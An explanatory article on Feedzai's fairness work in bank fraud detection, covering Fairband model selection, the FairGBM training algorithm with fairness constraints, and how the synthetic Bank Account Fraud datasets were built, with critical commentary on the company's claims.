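# Feedzai's fairness research under Nuno Sebastião: FairGBM and the Bank Account Fraud datasets

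## Why fraud detection raises fairness questions, and what Feedzai said about them

Feedzai sells fraud detection to banks and payment firms. Nuno Sebastião, a former engineer at the European Space Agency, founded it in 2011 with Paulo Marques and Pedro Bizarro. A company profile, Feedzai's *Nuno Sebastião*, listed him as co-founder, chairman and chief executive at the end of July 2026. Bizarro is chief science officer and runs Feedzai Research, which produced FairGBM and the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) datasets. FairGBM is an algorithm for training fairer models, and BAF is a public set of synthetic data for testing them. Feedzai (2026) said in March 2026 that it assesses 120 billion events a year, covering $9 trillion in payments. At that scale, even a small difference in error rates between two groups of customers affects many people.

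### Screening an account application

Banks use such software to decide, among other things, whether to open an account for a stranger who applies online. A fraudster can apply under a stolen or invented identity, spend the account's line of credit to the limit and disappear, leaving the bank with the loss. To prevent this, the bank uses a model to compute a risk score for each application and rejects those that score above a threshold.

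Some of the people who score above the threshold are honest. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, a paper from Bizarro's department, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) treat each of these false positives as a legitimate person denied a bank account and the credit that comes with it. They note that the European Union, where their data come from, regards holding a bank account as a basic right. A model that wrongly flags older applicants more often than younger ones therefore denies older people an essential service at a higher rate, whether or not anyone intended it.

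Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is no use for judging these models because fraud is so rare. The private Account Opening Fraud (AOF) dataset that Cruz and colleagues used covers over 500,000 applications from six months, with about 99 honest applicants for each fraudster. A rule that approves everybody would be 99% accurate on it and catch no fraud. Feedzai's researchers instead cap the false positive rate (FPR), the share of legitimate applicants whom the model flags, at 5%, a limit the business sets to avoid losing too many customers. They then measure the true positive rate (TPR), or recall, which is the share of fraudulent applications the model catches within that limit.

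The following counts are invented but close to what an ordinary model achieves on the bank's data. Of 100,000 applications, 1% are fraudulent.

| Applicants | Legitimate | False positives | FPR | Fraudulent | True positives | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 66,000 | 1,980 | 3% | 600 | 408 | 68% |
| 50 and over | 33,000 | 2,970 | 9% | 400 | 272 | 68% |
| All | 99,000 | 4,950 | 5% | 1,000 | 680 | 68% |

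This model is 94.7% accurate, which is worse than the useless rule, and it flags about seven honest people for every fraudster it catches. It satisfies equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. But it fails predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates (FPRs), because honest applicants aged 50 or over are three times as likely to be flagged as younger honest applicants. The usual measure of this gap is the FPR ratio, the lowest group FPR divided by the highest. Here it is 3/9, or 0.33, where 1 would mean parity. A single threshold for everybody produces this pattern whenever honest people in one group tend to get higher scores than honest people in another.

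Which fairness criterion matters depends on what a flag does to the person. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, distinguishes punitive settings from assistive ones. If a flag brings help, such as extra funding for a school project, the people harmed are those the model misses, and equal opportunity is the natural standard. Predictive equality fits better when a flag leads to a refusal, because the harm then falls on people flagged in error. In his conference slides, *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*, Bizarro points out that where the underlying rates differ between groups, a model cannot be optimal on several fairness measures together, so its builders have to pick one. He also warns against deleting age or gender from the data as a remedy, because the builders can then no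 longer measure the gap between groups.

### Where a remedy can act

Much of this work concerns gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts applications into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the requested credit is above a certain sum, and gives each group a score. One small tree predicts poorly, so gradient boosting builds a long sequence of them. After each tree, the software calculates the direction and strength of the change in each training application's score that would reduce the loss, a measure of the model's total error. It fits the next tree to those corrections, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the running score, and repeats. Cruz and colleagues compared five kinds of model on the bank data, and LightGBM, Microsoft's open-source gradient-boosting software, did best, ahead of random forests, single trees, logistic regression and neural networks.

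The standard training procedure does not take groups into account. The loss adds up errors over all applicants, so training will concentrate false positives among older people if that lowers the total.

Researchers usually sort the remedies into three types, based on when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by resampling so that every group is well represented. In-processing changes the training itself, typically by adding a fairness constraint to the objective. Post-processing changes the finished model's decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. In the example above, the bank would raise the threshold for applicants aged 50 and over and lower it for younger applicants until the two groups' false positive rates were equal.

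Cruz and colleagues criticized all three approaches. Cleaner data do not guarantee a fair model. In-processing methods work only for particular models and fairness measures, and none existed for many of the best algorithms. Group thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides, and it can only learn religion or ethnicity by asking. They also argued that correcting a biased model afterwards is inherently worse than learning a better one from the start.

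### Fairband and the 93% figure

Cruz and colleagues proposed changing how a team chooses among models, without altering the data or the training algorithm. Before Feedzai delivers a model to a client, it trains and compares hundreds of candidates that differ in their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the type of model, the size of the trees and the proportion of fraud cases in the training sample. Teams usually keep the candidate with the highest recall. But when Cruz and colleagues plotted some 10,000 configurations for each of three datasets, they found that fairness varied widely at every level of performance. A team that looks only at recall misses this variation and, on their evidence, tends to choose less fair models.

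Fairband, the best known of their methods, modifies an existing search procedure called Hyperband. In its most exploratory round, Hyperband trains 81 configurations on about 1.2% of the data, keeps the best third, trains those 27 on three times as much data, and continues in this way until one configuration remains, trained on the full set. Hyperband ranks the candidates by performance alone. Fairband ranks them by

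α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness,

where on the bank data performance is recall and fairness is the FPR ratio. The weight α can be fixed in advance, or the software can reset it at each step to 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5. Suppose the candidates so far average 0.6 on recall and 0.3 on fairness. Then α falls to 0.35, and the search leans towards fairer configurations. None of this needs extra training, since the same predictions on held-out data yield both numbers. It does assume that a configuration which strikes a good balance on a sliver of the data will still do so on all of it. The researchers found that the share of candidates offering an optimal trade-off rose as the search went on, which is some support for that assumption.

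Feedzai (2021) announced Fairband on 17 March as the "world's most advanced framework for AI fairness". According to the press release, Fairband raised fairness "by up to 93%, on average", with no additional training cost and a "near-zero sacrifice" in accuracy. The wording is odd because an average is not an upper limit. The number matches the 2020 preprint, in which the automatic version of Fairband improved fairness by 92.9% over ordinary Hyperband, averaged across four datasets, only one of which concerned banking.

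| Test | Fairness, Hyperband → Fairband | Relative change | Performance, Hyperband → Fairband | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 preprint, average of four datasets | up 35.4 points | +92.9% | down 5.6 points | −7.3% |
| 2020 preprint, bank data | 43.9 → 74.9 | +70.6% | 69.0 → 62.6 | −9.3% |
| 2021 paper, bank data | 35.2 → 74.2 | +111% | 68.4 → 64.0 | −6% |

A dataset on school funding requests, where fairness rose by 152%, raises the average considerably. The other three gains are between 70% and 77%. On the bank data, the case a Feedzai client would care about, the figure available before the announcement was therefore below 93%, and the later figure was above it.

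The gain rose from 71% to 111% because ordinary Hyperband, the baseline, happened to select less fair models in the second set of runs. Fairband reached an FPR ratio of about 0.74 or 0.75 both times. Against plain random search, which scored 45.0 for fairness in the 2021 experiments, the same Fairband result is a gain of about 65%. Because relative improvements depend so much on the baseline, the levels are a better guide. In the second set of runs, one group's false positive rate was nearly three times another's with Hyperband and about a third higher with Fairband.

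"Near-zero sacrifice" is harder to defend. A fall in recall from 68.4% to 64.0% means that about 44 more fraudsters in every thousand get through. A bank may well accept that loss in exchange for a fairer model. Cruz and colleagues estimated that the models Fairband chose would approve 411 more accounts a month for legitimate older applicants than the models Hyperband chose, which is probably the most useful number in either paper for weighing the trade-off. But the loss is still a sacrifice, and the researchers themselves write of a "known inverse relation between fairness and predictive performance".

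### Who said what

Feedzai's boldest claim came from Bizarro, who wrote in the post announcing FairGBM that "banks don't have to choose between fair models or models that perform well". He explained that Fairband looks for the fairest model it can find but does not force any model to be fair, whereas FairGBM builds a fairness constraint into training. In a September 2022 press release from Feedzai (2022), he said that "we don't need to compromise on accuracy to have fairness", and his later slides describe the need to choose between the two as an assumption that no longer holds. He made the same argument in June 2026, using FairGBM as his example, according to the episode notes for *How fragmented banking systems became fraud's best weapon, with Feedzai's Pedro Bizarro* (2026), from Backbase's banking podcast.

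Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the Fairband papers, which Bizarro co-authored. The Fairband results give good support to a weaker version, that a bank can often improve fairness greatly with a modest loss of recall. Whether FairGBM justifies the literal claim depends on its own experiments.

Sebastião is not an author of the Fairband, FairGBM or BAF papers, and his public remarks are more general. Ahead of HumanX, an AI conference held in Las Vegas in March 2025, Feedzai (2025) quoted him as saying that "AI should be a force for good" and that developers need strong policy frameworks. At the conference he interviewed Kamala Harris, the former US vice president. In his account of the event, *The Future of AI Depends on Trust* (2025), he argued that trust drives innovation rather than obstructing it and that "AI that isn't trusted won't be adopted". He also asked the people who build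 AI to act as its stewards and to include fairness and security in the design from the start. The post's line about a "false choice" is a quotation from Harris about safety and innovation, not a statement of Feedzai's position on fairness and performance.

To address bias, Sebastião recommends in the post regular audits with Aequitas Flow, Feedzai's open-source auditing tool, along with rebalanced data and diverse development teams. He does not mention FairGBM or the BAF datasets. In April 2025 he spoke on the same themes at a Money20/20 finance conference in Bangkok, in a session listed as "AI Stewardship Imperative" on the organisers' page, Money20/20's *Nuno Sebastião*. According to its description, the recording, Money20/20's *Five Principles to Build Trustworthy Finance w/ Feedzai CEO Nuno Sebastiao*, includes advice on detecting bias and building governance in early. He also discussed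 responsible AI with the podcast host Peter Renton. In his summary of the episode, *Nuno Sebastião, CEO of Feedzai, on completely rethinking fraud management*, Renton focuses on why financial firms must be able to explain a model's decisions. Neither the recording's description nor Renton's summary includes a fairness measurement attributed to Sebastião.

### Principles and products

The five principles come from the TRUST framework, which Feedzai (2025) launched at HumanX on 9 March 2025 as guidance for companies building generative AI. The letters originally stood for Transparent, Robust, Unbiased, Safe and Secure, and Tested. In a September 2025 version, shown in Bizarro's slides, U stands for "Universal", which covers accessibility as well as fairness. By September 2026, Feedzai had changed S to "Sustainable" and moved security under Robust on its page *Introducing the TRUST Framework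 for Responsible AI*.

For a bank that wants to apply it, the framework is mostly a checklist. The fairness questions in Bizarro's slides include whether a team has defined its fairness goals, audits regularly for bias and has a documented plan for reducing harm. They set no minimum FPR ratio, so a team could answer yes to all of them and still run a model with a wide FPR gap between groups. Feedzai's *Ethical AI Policy*, which staff must follow or face disciplinary action, also sets no targets and gives no results. In it, Feedzai cites Fairband, FairGBM and its Aequitas audits as evidence of its commitment and states that its product can measure bias and train less biased models.

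It is still unclear how Feedzai's products treat different groups in practice. The Fairband figures come from a test on historical applications, so the 411 extra accounts a month are an estimate, not a count of accounts a bank opened. Neither the policy nor the framework's launch materials give error rates by group for a model in use at a bank. Clients may well have such audits, but if they keep them private, outsiders cannot check them.

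Feedzai's announcement of its newest model, RiskFM, on 24 March 2026 also gave no false positive rates by age, gender or any other attribute. RiskFM is a foundation model, meaning one large model trained on financial data from many institutions instead of a separate model for each customer. Feedzai reported that it matches specially built models when trained on a single customer's data and beats them when trained on data from several institutions. In a post the following month, Feedzai (2026) described RiskFM as "currently in its research phase", so there may be little deployment to measure yet. Whether its error rates differ between groups will matter more if many banks adopt it, because banks that now use separate models, each with its own pattern of errors, would then share one.

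## FairGBM: how it trains a fairer model, and what its tests found

FairGBM changes the training itself, so that a gap between groups influences every new tree, whereas Fairband can only choose among the models that ordinary training produces. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) describe it in *FairGBM* as a version of LightGBM with fairness constraints and "little to no impact on predictive performance". Feedzai put the algorithm into its products and released the code for non-commercial use.

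### The constrained problem

Ordinary training looks for the scoring function f with the lowest average loss, L(f). FairGBM looks for the lowest loss among functions that also meet a fairness condition. For predictive equality, the condition for each group b is

highest group FPR − FPR of group b ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In the open-source software it is one percentage point by default, according to the documentation, Feedzai's *FairGBM*. Each group has its own condition, so the method can handle more than two groups, although the experiments used only two. Putting false negative rates in place of false positive rates gives equal opportunity.

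The classical way to solve such a problem is to fold the conditions into the quantity being minimized. The result is the Lagrangian:

ℒ(f, λ) = L(f) + λ₁c₁(f) + … + λₘcₘ(f).

Here c₁ to cₘ are the amounts by which the model violates each condition, and the weights λ₁ to λₘ, which cannot be negative, are the Lagrange multipliers. The larger a multiplier is, the more a violation of its condition adds to ℒ. The multipliers don't have to be chosen in advance, because training changes f to lower ℒ and changes the multipliers to raise it. As long as the model violates a condition, that condition's multiplier keeps growing, which pushes later trees harder to remove the violation. If the loss and the conditions are all convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, the two processes can settle on the solution of the original problem.

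Gradient boosting uses the slope of ℒ with respect to each applicant's score, but a false positive rate has no useful slope. The score f is the log-odds of fraud, so f = 0 corresponds to a 50% probability. Suppose the model flags everyone above that. Moving an honest applicant from −0.4 to −0.3 doesn't change the number of false positives, while moving them past 0 adds one. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at f = 0, where it is undefined.

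FairGBM replaces the jump with a smooth curve, a proxy. For an honest applicant the proxy is

log(1 + e^f),

which is close to 0 for very low scores, 0.69 at f = 0 and close to f itself for high ones. Its slope is 1/(1 + e^−f), the model's own estimate of the probability that the applicant is a fraudster. Honest people with high scores therefore get the strongest push downwards. This is also the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training applies to honest applicants, so adding the constraint amounts to giving honest people in different groups different weights. The software shifts the curve slightly so that it equals 1 at f = 0 and never falls below the true count.

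### One round of training

The proxy can be wrong about whether two groups have equal false positive rates. For example, two groups might each have ten honest applicants. In one group, nine score −3 and one scores 4. In the other, all ten score about −0.58. The proxy, which is the average of log(1 + e^f), is about 0.45 for both groups, but their actual false positive rates are 10% and 0%.

For this reason, FairGBM uses the proxy only to fit the trees, an idea Cruz and colleagues took from Andrew Cotter and his co-authors. In each round, the software computes the gradient of the proxy version of ℒ for every applicant, fits a tree to the negative of those gradients, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the scores. It also counts the actual false positives in each group and moves each multiplier by a step size times the true violation. This second step needs no proxy because ℒ is linear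 in each multiplier, with a slope equal to the violation.

This example of one round uses invented numbers. There are 1,000 applicants, 200 older and 800 younger, and fraud is rare enough to treat these as the numbers of honest applicants. The older group has the higher false positive rate, so the younger group's condition is the one not met, and its multiplier is 0.2. One honest applicant from each group has a score of 0, where the slope is 0.5.

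| Honest applicant | Gradient from the loss | Gradient from the constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 | +0.2 × 0.5/200 = +0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Younger | 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 | −0.2 × 0.5/800 = −0.000125 | 0.000375 |

A positive gradient means that lowering the score would lower ℒ. The constraint doubles the downward push on the older applicant and weakens the push on the younger one by a quarter. This example leaves out the shift in the curve and LightGBM's use of curvature to size its steps. If the actual false positive rates are 12% and 4% and the step size is 0.1, the software's default, the multiplier rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.208. With the default tolerance, the violation would be 0.07 and the new multiplier 0.207. Both changes are small, so the constraint's effect builds over many rounds.

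The tree, however, sorts applicants by their features and gives everyone in the same leaf the same correction. A leaf full of people who resemble older applicants will get a larger reduction, and any younger person in that leaf benefits too. The software therefore needs the group column only for training, and a bank using the finished model does not have to look up an applicant's group to choose a threshold.

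The method narrows the gap partly by making honest younger people look riskier. In the example, once the multiplier passes 0.8, the younger applicant's total turns negative and training raises that person's score. Some of this is unavoidable when a bank uses its whole allowance of false positives. In the earlier example of 100,000 applications, equalizing both groups' rates at 5% would spare 1,320 honest older people and flag an additional 1,320 honest younger people. A bank may reasonably prefer that distribution, but the same number of applicants would be wrongly flagged.

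FairGBM's convergence guarantees apply to a randomized classifier, which picks at random how many of the trees to use for each prediction, so two identical applicants could get different answers. A bank would want to use the final model, which always uses every tree. The guarantees don't cover that model, but it performed similarly to the randomized classifier when Cruz and colleagues compared the two on census and bank data.

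Catarina Belém, one of the algorithm's developers, went further in an interview that Feedzai published about the release, saying that FairGBM "guarantees the resulting machine learning model will make less biased predictions". But even with the randomized version, the constraints apply to the training data, and future applicants may be different.

### Fairness at the threshold the bank uses

A model can have equal false positive rates across groups at one threshold and very unequal rates at another. FairGBM measures violations at a fixed cut-off, normally a predicted probability of 50%. With fraud at around 1%, an ordinary model will put few applicants above that level, and a bank willing to flag up to 5% of honest customers would set its threshold much lower. Training would then equalize the rates for the few applicants with extreme scores but would not constrain them at the bank's own threshold.

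Nobody knows before training which threshold will yield a 5% false positive rate, so moving the threshold during training does not solve the problem. Cruz and colleagues instead add another constraint, with its own multiplier, that the overall rate must not exceed 5%. Training then shifts the whole distribution of scores until the 50% cut-off corresponds to the bank's limit, and the group constraints apply at that same cut-off. The overall constraint is off by default in the public software, so a user who forgets to set it could train a model that is fair at the 50% cut-off and then deploy it at a threshold where it is unfair.

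### The census tests

The published results date from 2022–23, so they do not cover fairness methods released since. Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on the five folktables tasks, which use US census survey data from 2018, and on Feedzai's private Account Opening Fraud (AOF) data. For each method, they trained 100 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters. They picked the best on validation data using Fairband's formula, in which α is the weight on performance, and then measured it on separate test data.

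The main competing method was exponentiated gradient, from the open-source package Fairlearn. It also uses multipliers, but it trains a new model on reweighted data each time it changes them. Its final classifier picks from these models at random. Each of its ten runs in these experiments trained ten models.

ACSIncome, the largest test described in detail, involves predicting which of 1.6 million people earn more than $50,000 a year. Performance is measured by accuracy, and fairness means equal false negative rates for men and women, where a false negative is a high earner whom the model misses. With α set to 0.75, the results were as follows.

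| Method | Fairness | Accuracy | Training time for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 9.9 hours |
| LightGBM | 74.6% | 81.1% | 4.6 hours |
| Exponentiated gradient | 93.8% | 81.6% | 99.4 hours |

FairGBM nearly eliminated the gap with no measurable loss of accuracy. It took about twice as long to train as LightGBM and a tenth as long as exponentiated gradient. André Cruz said in the Feedzai interview that FairGBM is "over 10 times faster" than the most popular alternative, which only just fits these figures. The accuracy result also holds when model selection gives fairness very little weight. With α at 0.95, FairGBM scored 81.8% on accuracy and 98.5% on fairness, compared with 82.0% and 70.8% for LightGBM.

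The other four tasks concern employment, changes of address, commuting time and public health insurance. FairGBM had the best trade-offs on employment and tied with exponentiated gradient on the other three. On health insurance, with α at 0.75, exponentiated gradient was slightly fairer, at 98.9% against 97.9%, and the two methods' accuracy was within a tenth of a point. Cruz also said in the interview that rival methods either take too long or lose a lot of performance. On census data, exponentiated gradient took too long but did not lose a lot of performance.

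### The bank data

The AOF data are a harder and more relevant test. They cover more than 500,000 online applications to a large European consumer bank over eight months, with 67 features for each. Most features are aggregates, such as the number of applications in the last hour. The bank could label an application as fraudulent or legitimate only after the account had been active for a few months.

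Fraudsters change tactics, so the researchers split the data by time. They trained the models on the first six months, selected among them on the seventh and tested on the eighth. A random split would have put fraud from the same period in both the training and test data, which would have inflated the results. The share of fraud ranged from 0.85% to 1.5% over the eight months and was higher towards the end. The protected groups were applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over. The researchers again measured performance as recall within the 5% limit on false positives. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the data are private, though Feedzai's BAF datasets offer a public counterpart.

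The FairGBM paper gives no formula for its fairness percentage. In the Fairband paper, Cruz and colleagues used the FPR ratio on AOF, and the FairGBM figures almost certainly do the same. Searches that ignored fairness scored between 34% and 45% in the Fairband experiments, which is consistent with LightGBM's 36% here when selection strongly favoured recall. For the census tasks, the percentage is most naturally read as the same ratio with false negative rates. The choice of rate matters there because if a model misses 20% of the positive cases in one group and 30% in the other, the ratio of false negative rates is 67%, but the ratio of true positive rates is 88%.

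| Weight on recall (α) | FairGBM fairness | FairGBM recall | LightGBM fairness | LightGBM recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90.1% | 64.7% | 78.4% | 55.8% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| 0.95 | 80.2% | 66.6% | 36.0% | 67.3% |

In the 0.75 row, which the paper features in its main results, FairGBM is fairer than LightGBM and catches more fraud. The recall comparison favors FairGBM because the LightGBM model in that row was itself chosen partly for fairness. On the validation month, LightGBM's high-recall model had 67.6% recall and 33.7% fairness, which scores 59.1 under the 0.75 formula. The formula instead selects a fairer model with 61.7% recall and 58.0% fairness, which scores 60.8. A bank that ignored fairness would have picked the high-recall model.

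A test of how much fairness reduces recall should start from the model such a bank would run, and the 0.95 row comes close to that. In that row, FairGBM's recall is 0.7 points lower than LightGBM's, so about seven more fraudsters in every thousand get through. However, the false positive rate of the worse-off group falls from 2.8 times the other group's to about 1.25 times. Cruz and colleagues found the difference in recall statistically insignificant. Each recall figure has a standard deviation of about one point, so this doesn't rule out a loss of recall, but it does make a large loss unlikely on these data. FairGBM's fairness was less stable, with a standard deviation of nine points against LightGBM's one.

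This result is considerably better than Fairband's, which gave up 4.4 points of recall to reach 74% fairness. The two sets of experiments used different periods and searches, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that changing the training gives a better trade-off between recall and fairness than choosing among ordinary models.

The paper's "little to no impact" is therefore a fair description of the bank results, but Bizarro's statement that banks do not have to choose between fairness and performance is too strong. FairGBM gives the bank much better options than before, yet moving from 80.2% to 90.1% fairness within its results still lowers recall from 66.6% to 64.7%, or 19 more missed fraudsters per thousand. The evidence also comes from one bank, one protected attribute and a single test month.

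### Missing comparisons and stated limits

The methods compared with FairGBM on the bank data were weak. The researchers left out exponentiated gradient because it returns only yes-or-no decisions, with no score that a bank could use to meet the 5% limit. A simpler Fairlearn method, grid search, tries a range of multipliers and produces ordinary single models. With α at 0.75, grid search reached 98.4% fairness but caught only 23.7% of the fraud, which few banks would accept.

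A bank would most want to see FairGBM compared with post-processing, which here means taking the best LightGBM model and setting a separate threshold for each age group. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that this gives perfect fairness on the data used to set the thresholds and works with any model that produces scores. They object, as they did in the Fairband paper, that it requires knowing each applicant's group and that correcting a finished model gives worse results. The first is a real practical constraint, though less so for age, which banks usually know. An experiment could test the second, but they did not include post-processing among their baselines, so the AOF results cannot show whether FairGBM beats two well-chosen thresholds. André Cruz, FairGBM's first author, and Moritz Hardt later made a comparison of that kind, but on the folktables census data.

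Cruz and colleagues note that FairGBM takes about twice as long to train as LightGBM and works only with gradient boosting, whereas exponentiated gradient can be applied to any binary classifier. They tested only the cross-entropy proxy and left alternatives, such as the straight-edged hinge curve, for future work. They also note that the constraints apply to group averages and do not require the model to treat similar individuals alike, so a person can still get an unfair decision from a model whose error rates are equal across groups.

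In the documentation, Feedzai calls FairGBM a research project, warns that its default settings will be less robust than LightGBM's, and urges users to tune the step size for the multipliers. The published results come from searches over 100 configurations, so a single model trained with the defaults is unlikely to match them.

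## The Bank Account Fraud datasets: how they were made and what they test

The Bank Account Fraud (BAF) suite is Feedzai's public substitute for the private bank data on which it tested FairGBM. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) describe how they generated it. The suite has six datasets, each with a million synthetic account applications modeled on real ones. Feedzai's project page, *Bank Account Fraud (BAF) Tabular Dataset Suite*, provides access to the data, a datasheet and the code for the baseline experiment.

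Jesus and colleagues do not name their source data, but *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2023) states in a footnote that BAF "was generated to be faithful to" the private Account Opening Fraud (AOF) data. The published descriptions are consistent with this, as both BAF and AOF cover eight months of online applications to one large bank, with fraud at around 1%. Each synthetic dataset is up to twice as large as the data it imitates.

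### The case against the older datasets

Researchers test most fairness methods on a few old datasets, and Jesus and colleagues object to the three most popular. UCI Adult comes from the 1994 US census. Its task, predicting who earns more than $50,000, matches no real census task, and its sampling relies on a poorly documented variable. COMPAS, a dataset of criminal justice risk assessments, has missing values, measurement bias and features that reveal the answer. People also influence decisions in criminal justice, so a model's error rates are a poor guide to what happens to defendants. German Credit covers applicants from 1973 to 1975, and users cannot recover anyone's sex from the column that combines it with marital status. The public datasets on banking fraud could not replace these three because they lacked usable protected attributes.

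Most of these complaints are about realism, so it is fair to hold BAF to the same standard.

### From real applications to synthetic ones

The source records come from people who applied online, between February and September, for an account with a credit card. The bank had already rejected applicants who failed regulatory checks, were under 18 or lived outside the country. Jesus and colleagues left these people out because nobody could find out whether they were fraudsters. They describe the bank's screening as minimal, which matters because heavier screening can distort the labels. In an earlier Feedzai experiment, described in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), Pombal, Cruz and colleagues mislabeled honest applicants from one group as fraudsters until the group's apparent fraud rate had doubled. Models trained on those labels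 wrongly flagged that group more often than the other.

Applicants filled in many of the fields themselves, so the data can contain honest mistakes as well as fraudsters' lies, and Jesus and colleagues know of no solution to this. This particularly affects how to read the age column. In the original data, older applicants have about twice the fraud rate of younger ones, but the age on a fraudulent application may belong to the person whose identity the fraudster stole. The researchers suggest that fraudsters prefer to pose as older people because banks give older customers larger credit lines. If so, honest older applicants face more suspicion because criminals choose to impersonate people their age.

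The researchers first reduced the number of features. They trained 200 LightGBM models on the original data, took the five best and pooled the 30 features that each used most often. This gave 43 distinct features, from which they picked 30 by hand, preferring those that were easy to interpret and did not duplicate others. The selection suits tree models better than simpler ones. When the researchers repeated the process with other algorithms, the final 30 included 24 of the features that single decision trees relied on but only 15 of those that logistic regression relied on. LightGBM therefore has some advantage over logistic regression when the two are compared on BAF.

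Next, they added random noise to every column and replaced exact ages and incomes with bands. Li (2026), who used BAF for a fraud-modeling project, lists age by decade and income by quantile. The other columns include how long the applicant has lived at the current address, how closely the email address resembles the applicant's name, and how many applications came from the same postcode in the past four weeks.

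The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the noisy records. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial rows, and the critic learns to distinguish them from real rows. Training repeatedly alternates between adjusting the generator to produce rows the critic is more likely to misclassify and adjusting the critic to classify them correctly. If training goes well, the artificial rows have much the same patterns as the real ones. Jesus and colleagues used CTGAN, a version designed for tables that mix categories with numbers that do not follow a bell curve. CTGAN has no built-in way to represent time, so they supplied the month as an extra column.

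GAN training is unreliable, so the researchers trained 70 CTGANs with different settings, which took an average of four and a half hours each. They drew 2.5 million rows from each generator, then sampled a million of these to approximately match the monthly application volumes and fraud rates in the original data. Twenty of the generators could not produce such a sample. From the rest, the researchers chose the generator whose data gave the highest recall when a model was both trained and tested on that data, since that is how other researchers would use the suite. Finally, they removed any synthetic row that exactly matched a real one and replaced some category names with codes.

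### What the privacy measures protect

These steps make it hard to trace a row back to a person. The generator was trained without applicants' exact details, and Feedzai has not released it, so an attacker cannot probe it for traces of its training data. The filter for exact matches gives limited protection, because a row that differs from a real application in one minor field would pass.

The usual formal standard is differential privacy. A procedure meets it if adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This limits how much an observer can learn about that person from the output, and a smaller ε means they can learn less. A common method is to add Laplace noise, which is random, centered on zero, and has a spread inversely proportional to ε.

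Jesus and colleagues used Laplace noise, but they do not claim a full privacy guarantee for the published data. They report a noise scale of 0.0001 without giving ε or the units of the columns, so a reader cannot calculate how strong the protection is. They also used the real records again to select the generator and filter out matches, which a strict guarantee would have to account for. They acknowledge that re-identification remains a potential issue.

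Some generators, including DPCTGAN and PATECTGAN, build differential privacy into their training. The researchers rejected them because the resulting data were not useful enough, but they give no figures for this. In their tests, a model trained and tested on records with the noise they added caught about 70% of fraud at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 75.4% on clean records. More noise would have protected applicants better but erased more of the patterns that make the data useful.

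### How closely the synthetic data match

Jesus and colleagues checked how well the synthetic data matched the real data by training and testing models on different combinations of the two. The figures below are for the anonymized version of the generator they selected.

| Training data | Test data | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Synthetic | Real | 62.7% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 56.0% |
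| Real | Synthetic | 37.2% |

In the second row, a model trained only on synthetic applications still catches about five-sixths as much real fraud as one trained on real applications, so the synthetic data must contain many of the genuine patterns. The last row is less encouraging, because a model trained on real fraud catches only half as much of the synthetic kind. This suggests that many synthetic fraud cases lack the signs that identify real fraud. The noise alone lowered the result by about five points, so most of the drop must have come from the generator.

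The correlations between individual features and fraud support the same conclusion. Across the 25 numerical features, the average difference between the real and synthetic data is 0.011, which matters because the correlations themselves average only about 0.03. The two strongest fall from 0.090 and 0.089 in the real data to 0.050 and 0.037 in the synthetic data. Jesus and colleagues suggest that detection is harder on the synthetic data because correlations are slightly weaker for most features, but by their own figures 14 of the 25 are stronger and only nine are weaker. The weakening of the two strongest correlations is a more likely explanation. Jesus and colleagues also report that only one feature changes the direction of its relationship with fraud, but their table shows two, both with correlations close to zero.

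Some values in these synthetic records are impossible. In Li's list, the average number of applications per hour over the previous six hours ranges from −211 to 24,763. The negative rates are presumably a by-product of the noise or the generator. They would do little harm to a tree model, which uses only the order of the values.

BAF is still useful for comparing methods, since every method is tested on the same data, but a method's recall on BAF doesn't predict the recall a bank would achieve. Jesus and colleagues warn against deploying models trained on the suite, because fraud changes quickly and depends on its context. The data also come from one bank in one country, so a method that does well on them might do worse elsewhere.

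### Three biases, six datasets

The Base dataset roughly keeps the original's imbalances. The other five, Variants I to V, come from the same generator, but the researchers altered the sampling or added columns to introduce particular biases. They drew on the taxonomy of Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, who had injected similar biases into the private data.

Group size disparity means that the groups differ in size. In Base, 77% of applicants are in the younger group. When Pombal, Cruz and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, models treated the groups equally on average, even when one group made up 99% of the data. But the results varied widely between assignments, and a bank has only one dataset, so its model could still be unfair by chance.

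Prevalence disparity means that the fraud rate differs between groups, as it does between older and younger applicants in Base. Its effect on false positives follows from an identity that Pombal, Cruz and colleagues take from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. For each group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR,

where p is the group's fraud rate, precision is the share of flagged applications that really are fraudulent, and TPR is recall. If precision and recall are the same for both groups, the group with more fraud must have the higher false positive rate. With the fraud rates in Base, 0.9% and 1.8%, the FPR ratio would be about 0.5.

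Separability disparity means that fraud is easier to detect from the features in one group than in another. Suppose fraudsters tend to use fake email addresses when they pose as older people but not when they pose as younger people. A feature that detects fake addresses would then catch fraud mainly among applications in older people's names, even if both groups had the same fraud rate. To create this bias, Jesus and colleagues added two artificial columns in which the values for fraudulent and honest applications are further apart for one group than for the other.

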